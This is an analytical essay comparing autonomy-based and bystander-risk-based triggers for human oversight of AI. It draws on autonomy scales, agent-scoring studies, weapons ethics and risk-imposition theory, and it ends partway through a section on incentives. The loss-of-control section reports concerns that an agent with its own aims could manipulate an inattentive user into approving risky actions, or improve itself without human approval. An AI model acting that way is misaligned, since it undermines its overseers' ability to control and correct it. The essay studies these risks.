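# Should human oversight of AI depend on risk to bystanders or on machine autonomy?

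## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means keeping people able to approve, watch, correct or stop what an automated system does. Laws, technical standards and company policies all require some oversight, though seldom the same amount for every system. A self-driving car needs more attention than software that tidies a spreadsheet, and whoever writes a rule has to identify the feature that separates them. An oversight trigger is the feature of a system, or of its use, that makes a rule require human involvement.

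Oversight could depend on a system's autonomy, the degree to which it selects and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving them. It could instead depend on the harm the system could do to bystanders, the people it endangers who neither operate it nor agreed to the risk. Autonomy and risk to bystanders often rise together, and rule-writers often treat them as one thing. But some of the most serious uses of software are high in one and low in the other.

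### The two rules

The autonomy rule requires more human involvement when a system does more by itself. If two systems could do the same harm to the same people, the one that acts with less human direction must have more human involvement. Changing who could get hurt does not change how much involvement the rule requires. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) states a plain version of this rule: "Higher autonomy levels demand correspondingly more rigorous governance controls." The framework grades AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools or acting on outside systems.

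The bystander rule requires more human involvement as the expected harm to people outside the operation grows, regardless of how much the machine does alone. Expected harm is the probability of each possible injury multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone exposed. A one-in-1,000 chance of injuring one passer-by therefore carries the same expected harm as a one-in-100,000 chance of injuring a hundred equally badly. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

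Both rules are circular unless someone fixes a baseline. Suppose an inspector catches most of a system's dangerous errors. The remaining risk is then small, so a rule based only on that risk would no longer require the inspector. Without the inspector, the risk would rise again. The bystander rule therefore has to count the harm that would follow if nobody checked.

The autonomy rule has a similar, arguably worse, difficulty. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scoring scheme for AI agents, measures autonomy on a five-step scale that runs from explicit approval of every action to no human review of individual actions. On such a scale, a system can't be fully autonomous if a person approves each step. The rule must therefore either limit autonomy itself or add scrutiny somewhere other than in the individual decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should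 Not be Developed*, argue for a limit. They would rule out agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. The TrustX framework instead adds governance as autonomy rises.

### When to involve people, and how

A trigger determines when a rule requires human involvement. The form of that involvement, meaning what the people must do, is a separate choice. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system act and can intervene. In a prior review, somebody examines and approves a system, or a type of use, before deployment. In a later audit, somebody checks the logs after the system has acted.

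It is easy to confuse what triggers oversight with the form it takes, because many schemes tie the two together in one table. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses risk as the trigger and bases the form on the level of risk. It calls for a human on the loop at low to medium risk, a human in the loop at medium to medium-high risk, and a "human in command" at the highest risk, especially where lives are at stake. Under this scheme, factory software that predicts when machines need maintenance can run under supervision, but a decision to shut down production needs a person. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, likewise refers high-consequence decisions to a human before they are carried out.

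But the same trigger can lead to different forms of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes that operators combine approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and match the mixture to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also allows operators to relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. That change is based on evidence about the agent, and the action itself may be as dangerous as before.

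The word "oversight" can also cover two different kinds of measure, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's work, such as programmed limits or a person who must approve an output. They use "oversight" for measures that either come after the event or belong to policy and governance, such as incident reports, audits and liability. "Supervision" covers both. They acknowledge that the distinction is less firm than it looks, using the example of an automated production line and a human quality inspector. A manager can describe the production line as one system and the inspector as its overseer, or describe the two together as a single system with a human in the loop.

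The distinction between oversight and control matters to the person in danger. An audit after a car hits someone can identify the cause and make another collision less likely, but it can't prevent the one that has already happened. Manheim and Homewood note that even preventive oversight depends on control, since an alarm helps only if somebody can act on it. The law uses "oversight" more loosely. In the European Commission's published text, Article 14 of the AI Act is titled "Human oversight", yet it requires that people be able to override a high-risk system's output and halt it with a stop button, which is control in Manheim and Homewood's terms. An oversight trigger in this wider legal sense can therefore require either control or oversight in their narrower sense.

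### Operators, users, bystanders and affected persons

In this report, the operator is the person or organisation that puts a system to use and could stop it. The AI Act's nearest term is "deployer". Its own term "operator" is broader and also covers providers, importers and distributors, most of whom could not stop a particular machine at a given moment. In robotics, *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (Scholtz, 2002) uses "operator" more narrowly, to mean someone who adjusts a robot's control settings or takes over and drives it remotely. Who holds the power to stop a system also varies by field. *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence* (Kowalczewska, 2024) observes that military discussions emphasise oversight by commanders, whereas the AI Act relies more on the companies that provide the system.

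A user is someone who uses the system for their own ends, and may also be its operator. The person wearing an insulin pump is both user and operator, while the passenger in a driverless taxi is only a user, because the company runs the fleet. The AI Act mentions users without defining them, as RTR's *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, points out.

The term "bystander" entered robotics research to describe people who share a space with a robot. Scholtz's bystander does not explicitly interact with the robot but has to coexist with it, and so needs some idea of what it will do. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review of research on how robots signal their movements, adds that the bystander shares neither the robot's task nor its goal, and gives the example of a person meeting a robot in a corridor. Physical nearness is too narrow a test for questions of oversight,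 because software can harm people in another country. In this report, a bystander is anyone who is exposed to harm from a system but has no part in operating it and has not consented to the risk.

An affected person is anyone a system's output has consequences for. This includes bystanders and people judged with the system's help, such as job applicants. The AI Act also uses the term but doesn't include it in its final list of definitions, although the European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, did. RTR interprets the term as covering people who are subject to a system's use or otherwise affected by it. Its examples include people talking to a chatbot and employees whose workplace introduces a high-risk system.

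The bystander rule has a narrow version, which covers only people outside the operation, and a broad version, which covers everyone affected. The two differ on software that ranks job applicants. Applicants are hardly outside an operation that exists to assess them, so only the broad version covers harm to them. Read literally, however, the broad version also covers users, even those who knowingly accepted the risk. This is a drawback if consent is part of the reason for protecting bystanders.

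### Four cases

An automatic insulin pump treats people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor reads the wearer's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the insulin every 5 to 10 minutes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of such systems. That is 144 to 288 adjustments a day, some of them while the wearer sleeps, so no one could approve each one. Human scrutiny comes before the pump is sold, when the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, reviews the software that adjusts the dose.

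The pump is highly but not fully autonomous. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) report in *Fully closed-loop systems* that all commercial systems still need the wearer to enter carbohydrates for the best results. Specialists disagree about whether a "fully closed-loop" pump is one that needs no meal announcements, one that needs no input, or one with no human involvement even in oversight. A new consensus framework, described by Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, would require fully closed-loop systems to work without mandatory meal or activity announcements and to limit the time glucose spends below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, to less than 1%. The framework would therefore hold more autonomous pumps to a stricter standard for results without requiring more approvals from the wearer.

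A trial that Lal and colleagues review gives some idea of how far autonomy and harm can move separately. Adults using an open-source system either stopped announcing meals for 12 weeks or carried on. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range, against 69% for the others. The adjusted difference of 2.2 percentage points fell within the margin that the researchers had set for calling the two approaches comparable, though these are preliminary results. The machine did more and its wearers fared about as well. Whatever risk remained fell mainly on them. (Mainly, because a wearer who passes out at the wheel endangers other people too.)

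A driverless taxi also has high autonomy, choosing its speed, its lane and when to turn, but it endangers pedestrians and cyclists who did not choose to use it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) quotes a standard requiring authorised automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Safety also depends on how the vehicle is used. Manheim and Homewood point out that a safety plan may assume a passenger can take over in heavy rain, and that the plan fails when the car carries children.

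A spreadsheet assistant proposes a formula, and the user accepts or deletes it. In a household budget, the likely damage is a wrong total, but in a hospital's dosing sheet the same assistant could cause a patient to get the wrong dose. A trigger for oversight therefore has to depend on how a system is used as well as how it is designed.

The last case is software that proposes strike targets to a military officer, who approves or rejects each one. The software doesn't fire weapons, so its autonomy is low as long as the officer really decides. Civilians risk being killed if they live near a target or if the software mistakes them for one.

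On the narrow version of the bystander rule, the four cases fill a table.

| | Low risk to bystanders | High risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| **High autonomy** | Insulin pump: the autonomy rule requires much human involvement, the bystander rule little | Driverless taxi: both rules require much |
| **Low autonomy** | Spreadsheet assistant: both rules require little | Strike-target software: the autonomy rule requires little, the bystander rule much |

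The rules agree about the taxi and the spreadsheet assistant. The autonomy rule requires more oversight of the pump, while the bystander rule requires more of the strike-target software. The officer's approval already keeps that software's autonomy low, so the autonomy rule adds little. The bystander rule could still require prior review of the software, a second approver or an audit of past strikes. Civilian law has a similar provision for remote biometric identification. Article 14 generally bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, even though the system has only named someone.

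### Why the tests get mixed

Most real regimes use both tests. Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of a system, but leaves open what happens when risk and autonomy call for different levels of oversight. Regimes combine the tests partly because autonomy can itself be dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues hold that risks to people grow as a user cedes control to an agent. This is plausible for a single system, since civilians would probably be worse off if the strike-target software could fire by itself. But the more autonomous of two different systems is not necessarily the more dangerous. The pump, for example, is much more autonomous than the strike-target software but poses less danger to bystanders.

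Even when a scheme scores impact and autonomy on separate scales, the impact score can partly measure autonomy. *Recursive Governance* scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Its benchmark for an impact of 5 is a system whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker with consequential authority, and its benchmark for 10 is a system that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Having a person make the decision therefore lowers the impact score. The scheme deals with financial and operational harm, but the same benchmarks applied to weapons would put the strike-target software at about 5, however many civilians lived near the targets.

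Combining autonomy and risk to bystanders in a formula doesn't avoid the choice either. A regulator might score each from 1 to 10, giving the pump 9 for autonomy and 1 for risk, and the strike-target software 1 for autonomy and 9 for risk. Adding the scores gives 10 for both systems, and multiplying them or taking the higher one gives 9 for both. Any formula that treats the two scores alike will rank the systems equally, so a regulator who wants to treat them differently has to decide which score should count for more.

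## Machine autonomy as the test

A rule based on autonomy needs a way to measure how autonomous a system is. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale for automation in general. At level 1 a person does everything without the computer's help, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion once the person approves, which puts a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without the person.

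### What the scales measure

The best-known levels are probably the ones for cars. SAE, an engineering body, defines six in the current edition of its standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). A level 0 car has no driving automation. Level 1 supports steering or speed and level 2 supports both, but at either level the driver must supervise continually. At level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over while the defined conditions hold. A level 5 car can drive itself in any conditions a human can.

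The level applies to whichever feature is engaged, so a car can change level during a trip. It also describes the role the designers intended for the human, so if a driver stops watching the road under level 1 cruise control, they still count as the driver and the level is still 1. SAE defines the levels by the roles of the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, and does not include pedestrians. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment, though it may matter more to someone stepping off a kerb than anything else the car does. SAE states that the document is not a safety standard, and a regulator who read the levels as degrees of danger would be misusing them.

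Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade software agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without user involvement. They illustrate every level with the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

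At level 1 the user is an "operator", which here means only the person doing the work. The user plans the research, finds the reports and downloads the data. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The agent might read and summarise reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's work at any point, for example if it starts inventing references.

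A level 3 user is a consultant. The agent makes the plan and carries it out, stopping to ask which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over directly.

At level 4 the user only approves. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, picks its own datasets, and contacts the user when it needs a password or reaches an action the user marked in advance as needing approval. It chooses a format for the final report and asks the user to approve or reject it. At level 5 the agent produces the whole report alone, and the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

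Moving from one level to the next doesn't change who could get hurt, and the same five levels would fit an agent that dispatches ambulances. Feng and colleagues state that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what an agent is able to do. In their terms, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision is highly autonomous, more so than an agent with many powerful tools that keeps asking for feedback.

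In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as one of four properties of an agent. Their autonomy scale runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. The second property, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. The other two are the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue and the range of tasks it can handle.

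Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Go-playing program AlphaGo at A.3 for autonomy, the same as the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it can use tools such as a web browser. On efficacy, AlphaGo gets 1 out of 5 because it can affect only a game of Go, while Claude gets 3. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 on both scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the strength of oversight should correspond directly to an agent's independence, which taken literally would give AlphaGo as much oversight as Claude. They also say that agents confined to a simulation may need only basic controls. The second statement seems right, and it implies that autonomy alone can't determine the amount of oversight.

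The same level can also mean different things on different scales. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several. Level 4 on the driving scale means that the car itself handles a failure. On a scale of human oversight, it means that the AI acts first and tells a person afterwards. On a scale based on test tasks, it means that the system can do work that takes a person about a day, which is a measure of ability. A law that required human approval "from level 4" would have to specify which scale it used.

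### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues also tried to measure autonomy without running the agents. They examined the code that connects language models to tools and users in applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes. Two of these, the actions an agent can take and the limits on its environment, concern impact. The other three concern oversight: how far the developer has fixed the sequence of interactions, when the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

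The scores for several attributes each depend on one or two settings. AutoGen's human input setting has three values. With "always", the agent asks for input after every step, which scores low for autonomy. With "terminate", it involves the user only in deciding when to stop. With "never", it doesn't wait for a person, which scores high. Permission to execute code scores high on actions, because code can do almost anything software can. Running outside a protective container scores high on environment, because the agent could alter the machine it runs on.

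Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight applications got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for never consulting a person. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well about whether a person was in the loop (0.65). Their agreement about what actions the agent could take was poor (0.30), partly because developers add their own tools.

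The method is cheap, and it is safer than running an unknown agent to see what happens, but it can mislead. One agent in an application may consult a person while several others work beneath it with no human input. Cihon and colleagues also couldn't say whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. And only three of the five attributes concern human involvement, so a regulator who added up all five would be measuring power as well as autonomy.

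Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact in practice, and they propose a test that would. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches that rate. The least involvement the agent needs to reach it determines its autonomy level. But an agent that fails alone because it is waiting for permission would get the same low level as one that fails because it is incompetent, even though the incompetent one went ahead and made mistakes.

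### Autonomy as a sign of risk

Most of the case for the autonomy rule relies on autonomy only as evidence of danger. Those arguments would be redundant if a regulator already knew how likely each system was to injure anyone, and how badly. The other arguments would be unaffected.

The autonomy test starts from the premise that fewer human checks let more errors through. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are harmful errors, and a person reviews every action. If the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful errors stopped before they do damage, is 80%, then 20 errors get through. If nothing else changes, removing the reviewer lets all 100 through.

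But other things often change too. A better system with an error rate of 0.1% would let 10 errors through with nobody checking, half as many as the worse system with its reviewer. Feng and colleagues accept that a user who can't follow very complex information may spoil work that the agent would have got right alone. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as autonomy rises, because people lose track of a process they no longer carry out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with a simulated control task, explored intermediate levels of automation as a way of keeping people involved and aware of the situation. If autonomy does reduce attention, the autonomy rule demands most from reviewers when they are least able to catch errors. So the premise is sound when comparing one system with and without a competent check,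 but much weaker for ranking different systems.

A second argument is that agents act quickly and can be copied. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. A thousand copies of one agent can also make the same mistake within the same hour, before anyone has seen the first result, unlike a thousand clerks, who make different mistakes on different days.

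But the number of copies depends on how a system is deployed, and a system with little autonomy can have many copies. Software that only makes recommendations will spread a single error just as widely if a thousand officials accept its advice. Copying also helps with repairs, since one update can fix every copy. A rule aimed at this danger would work better if it were based on the number of copies, the system's speed and how easily someone can undo its actions.

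In war, autonomy might make harm more frequent rather than more severe on each occasion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. A regulator who compared civilian deaths per strike would miss this effect, because that rate does not account for strikes that would otherwise not have happened. This is still an argument based on risk, but no one can assess that risk by examining a single weapon.

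The stronger argument for using autonomy is practical. A regulator usually has to decide before deployment, when nobody knows who might be harmed. If an agent can browse the web and run code, nobody can list everyone it might affect, but the regulator can check its settings to see whether it waits for approval. The scores from Cihon and colleagues give this argument some support, since the researchers agreed much more about human involvement than about possible actions, although ten applications is a small sample. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", for which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its model, tools and environment. Giving the agent a new tool could invalidate its certificate.

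Such a certificate establishes the role that the developer designed for the user. Feng and colleagues show that this role can reveal little about risk. They compare an agent that can make money by itself with one that needs a single simple approval to do so. The two are at different autonomy levels but pose similar risks. Users may also misunderstand their role. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite research in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

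Autonomy also may not be the right property to inspect if the concern is victims nobody can foresee. The unsupervised calculator agent is highly autonomous but can reach almost no one. An agent's tools, permissions and network access are better indicators of whom it could reach. Inspectors can check these before deployment, as they can autonomy, although the raters' poor agreement on actions suggests that such checks need better methods.

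### Losing control

The remaining argument from risk concerns systems that their operators can't stop. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this argument for AI agents. It ranks systems by autonomy. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue. Up to the fourth level, the developer decides what functions exist and can therefore block some of them, such as communication with third parties. At the fifth level, the model writes and runs new code, so it can do things the developer never foresaw.

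Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values using statements about agents from sources that included industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, and that both risks and benefits rise for efficiency and assistance. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. Their catalogue of what could go wrong is useful, but they didn't count how often things did go wrong at each level of autonomy, so their work doesn't show how steeply risk rises or where the harms begin to outweigh the benefits.

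The main historical example from proponents of the autonomy test is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people cross-checked the warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong reason to have people check before anyone launches a nuclear weapon. But the bystander rule would require the same check, because a launch would endanger so many people, so the example can't show which rule is better.

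If a system's operator permanently loses the ability to stop it, everyone becomes a bystander, because the company's own engineers are as exposed as a stranger in another country. Some scientists want a fixed limit well before that point. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports an international call to prohibit any AI system from improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

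The two rules lead to the same result in this extreme case, because the bystander rule requires the most oversight when everybody is in danger. Autonomy serves as an early warning, which may be valuable because past accidents are a poor guide to the probability of an irreversible loss of control.

An agent's level of autonomy is an unreliable warning of loss of control. Even the level 5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scale has an off-switch, and they think careful development of such agents may be justified inside a closed environment where their actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise reject full autonomy unless a system's effects are contained, its behaviour is reliably aligned with human aims and its capabilities are limited. Feng and colleagues also worry that a level 4 agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky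 actions, even though a human would be in the loop throughout. To guard against loss of control, a rule would have to test whether the operator can stop the system, which an autonomy score doesn't measure.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to Mitchell and colleagues. It accepts that the dangers are real but defends agents that work within a delegated scope, carry authenticated credentials and owe duties of loyalty to the people they act for. It also points to the heavy investment in agents and concludes that whether to build them is no longer quite the question. That investment shows that people will build agents, but not that they should. The argument about scope is better, but it narrows the disagreement, because an agent that stays within a delegated scope resembles the semi-autonomous systems that Mitchell and colleagues prefer. The two sides still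 disagree about whether the limits would hold.

The words "beyond predefined constraints" in Mitchell and colleagues' definition of a fully autonomous agent therefore matter a great deal. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored could execute code, so a ban on everything that writes and runs code would cover a good deal of ordinary software. A ban on agents that can escape their constraints is narrower and easier to defend, but an inspector would have to judge how strong the constraints are as well as whether an agent can run code.

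Opponents of full autonomy also differ on how long their objection should last. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) holds that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings is premature "at this stage of development". That fits an argument from risk, which should weaken if systems become safer. Mitchell and colleagues say that humans should always keep some control, even over artificial general intelligence. A permanent requirement is hard to justify from risk alone, because it needs a reason that would still apply if the machine proved safer.

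### Reasons that do not depend on risk

One such reason is responsibility. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on autonomous weapons, says that moral responsibility usually requires control over one's own decisions, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act on one's intentions. Perhaps nobody meets all three conditions when a machine makes a choice in a fraction of a second. In that case, a person harmed by the choice, or that person's family, has no one to hold to account.

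Adding a person doesn't necessarily solve this. *Meaningful human command* describes soldiers in complex information environments who become a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they take the blame for a system over which they had little control. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target may be in that position, and a rule requiring the officer's approval would then provide someone to blame but little real responsibility. The paper proposes "advance control directives", through which people would exercise command before the weapon is used.

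Wood (2024) doubts that the responsibility gap is often real, arguing that for almost all "autonomous" weapons, some human is ultimately and obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for what follows. This is persuasive when a commander sends a weapon into a particular area, but less so when a general-purpose agent causes harm while carrying out a user's harmless request that its developer never knew about.

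Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, takes the independence of such systems more seriously, but separates blame from compensation. Punishment requires a morally responsible person, but someone who isn't morally responsible can still owe compensation because they caused the harm, benefited from the system, or perhaps accepted the responsibility in advance. The law could therefore close much of the gap by deciding beforehand who pays, without requiring anyone to approve individual actions. Eggert thinks being able to put wrongs right has value of its own, but she would find it "fetishistic" to prefer a world with more harm just to give the duty to repair it a firmer basis. On that view, responsibility can decide between two systems that are about equally safe, but it can't justify using a much more dangerous one.

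The other independent reason is that it may be wrong to hand some decisions to a machine at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the position that taking a human life requires human moral agency, so delegating the decision to a machine violates human dignity whatever the outcome. Surveys can measure this attitude separately from concern about outcomes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion in nine countries, asked people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers deliberately left civilian protection and military effectiveness out of these questions.

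Eggert defends the position by arguing that deciding whom to harm requires what she calls moral receptiveness, the ability to perceive that a situation has moral features, reason about how they conflict, and care about getting the decision right. She holds that current AI systems lack these capacities, and that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. For the same reason, it would be wrong to appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, arguably even if the sentences turned out well. This argument isn't about risk, so no measurement of risk could answer it.

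One objection is that people often lack moral receptiveness too, especially when they are frightened or exhausted in a war. Eggert answers that this disqualifies some humans but does not qualify any machines. Her argument concerns narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks. A language model that can discuss a moral dilemma at length gives some reason to doubt the claims about perceiving and reasoning, though it could produce moral reasoning without caring about the answer.

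The harder objection concerns the people at risk. Suppose human-controlled weapons would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous ones 60. Requiring human control would then lead to 40 more deaths, and it isn't clear that those 40 people would feel their dignity had been respected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the view that restricting the safer weapon would be ethically problematic, and that there may even be an obligation to use it. Eggert treats the lack of moral receptiveness as one reason against delegation, which a large enough reduction in harm could presumably outweigh. But someone who holds that delegated killing is wrong whatever the outcome has to accept the 40 additional deaths.

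Delegation may also leave human judgement in place. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that people choose a system's behaviour in advance, and that this changes the moral situation. Others may know how the system will behave and adjust their own conduct. The programmers don't know who the victims and beneficiaries will be, and that ignorance can justify a choice that would be unjustifiable for someone on the spot. Eggert is troubled by a similar possibility, that an impermissible act might become permissible because a machine performed it. Many people think it wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If the wrong lies partly in what the act reveals about the person pushing, a robot's push might lack that part of it. Francis and Karhu suggest that the important judgement is made at the programming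 stage, which would favour prior review over approval of each action. But other people can adjust their conduct only if they know beforehand how a system will behave, and they may not know this about an agent that makes new plans for each situation.

Even if the delegation argument succeeds, it supports reserving certain decisions for people, not a rule under which oversight rises steadily with autonomy. It leaves open how much checking everything else should get. Eggert thinks moral receptiveness may be decisive in criminal sentencing and irrelevant to sorting recycling, however little help the sorting machine needs. The insulin pump would presumably be exempt as well, since adjusting a dose for its wearer involves no judgement about whom to harm. The strike-target software would pass as long as the officer really made each decision, no matter how many civilians lived nearby.

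## Risk to bystanders as the test

Defenders of the bystander rule argue that a system needs more human involvement if it endangers outsiders than if it poses an equal danger to its own users. Civilians who live near a proposed target, for example, don't operate the strike-target software, and nobody asked them whether they accept the danger.

Adding up expected harm can't justify giving bystanders more protection than users, because identical injuries to either count the same in the total. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, criticizes utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by their total good and bad results, on these grounds. The theory makes no moral distinction between taking a serious risk yourself for some advantage and exposing someone else to the same risk for that advantage. Anyone who wants extra protection for bystanders needs a reason to care who bears the risk. The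 usual reasons are consent, reciprocity and incentives.

### Consent

Someone who wears an insulin pump knows roughly what could go wrong, benefits from it and can take it off. A pedestrian doesn't get to choose whether to be exposed to the risk from a driverless taxi. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it.

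Robert Nozick raised an obvious difficulty in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): if killing a stranger violates her rights, how small must the chance of killing her be before imposing that risk does not? Without a lower limit, nobody could drive a car or light a stove without violating someone's rights, since virtually all activity imposes some risk on others. Hayenhjelm and Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis" in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012).

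Steel (2026) shows in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that giving everyone a veto can't work even in principle. Suppose that going for a drive very slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, while staying at home very slightly raises the chance that the floor collapses and kills the downstairs neighbour. The driver must do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto.

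*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to defend the right against the paralysis objection. Under the first, a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The second treats every imposed risk as an infringement that the person responsible may commit but must compensate for. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the objection is probably fatal unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies. Small risks also accumulate. If the threshold were one in a million, a thousand activities could each stay just below it and together give one person about a 0.1% chance of dying.

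Hansson's solution is to consider the whole system of risk-taking. He argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social practice that works to that person's advantage. For example, pedestrians bear the risks of traffic but also benefit from ambulances, buses and deliveries. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) likewise tries to account for the rights of both the people who impose risks and those who bear them.

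Steel adds a way to decide what is equitable. No single pedestrian may forbid a car to pass, but a community can decide how people may drive, and in a democracy it does so through law. This seems to be the best version of the consent argument. It gives the public a reason to demand more of an operator when the people at risk can neither agree nor get out of the way, but it doesn't give bystanders a veto.

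### Reciprocity

George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, based the bystander's claim to compensation on unequal risk. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that much of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, follows a principle of reciprocity. People must put up with the risks they impose on one another in roughly equal measure, but they can claim for injuries from a risk greater in degree, and different in kind, from any they impose in return. Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so an owner or pilot is liable for a collision only if there was negligence. But homeowners don't endanger the planes overhead, so the owner of a plane that crashes into a house must pay even if everyone was careful.

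Fletcher used the same idea to explain *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case in which water from a new reservoir broke into an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir was legal, but its owner had to pay. Fletcher thinks the owner would have won in textile country, where there were many mills, dams and reservoirs and landowners exposed one another to the risk of flooding.

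A driverless taxi endangers pedestrians who pose little danger to it, much as the plane endangers the house. The taxi and other cars are closer to two planes that endanger each other, but an empty taxi has nobody aboard to get hurt, so the other drivers bear more risk than they impose. Under reciprocity, people around the same machine therefore have different claims, which a simple count of bystanders would miss.

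Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. In most of the cases here, these considerations also favour the bystander. A taxi company can change its software more easily than pedestrians can avoid streets, and it collects the fares. But the same considerations would count against a bystander who could easily have stepped aside, or who gained most from the activity.

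A more serious limitation is that Fletcher's remedy is compensation. He explicitly says that unequal risk does not entitle its victims to stop the activity, because society may need it. Endörfer also regards compensation as a compromise where a ban would be extremely burdensome. Requiring human oversight therefore needs a further argument. That argument is easy to make when the likely harm is death, since the person who died can't be compensated, or when victims couldn't trace their injury to an operator. If the likely harm is scratched paintwork, making the operator pay may be enough.

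### Incentives

Suppose a safety check costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of damage, of which only $500,000 would fall on the operator. An operator that counts only its own losses won't pay for the check. If the whole $3 million fell on the operator, it would pay for the check without a regulator requiring it.

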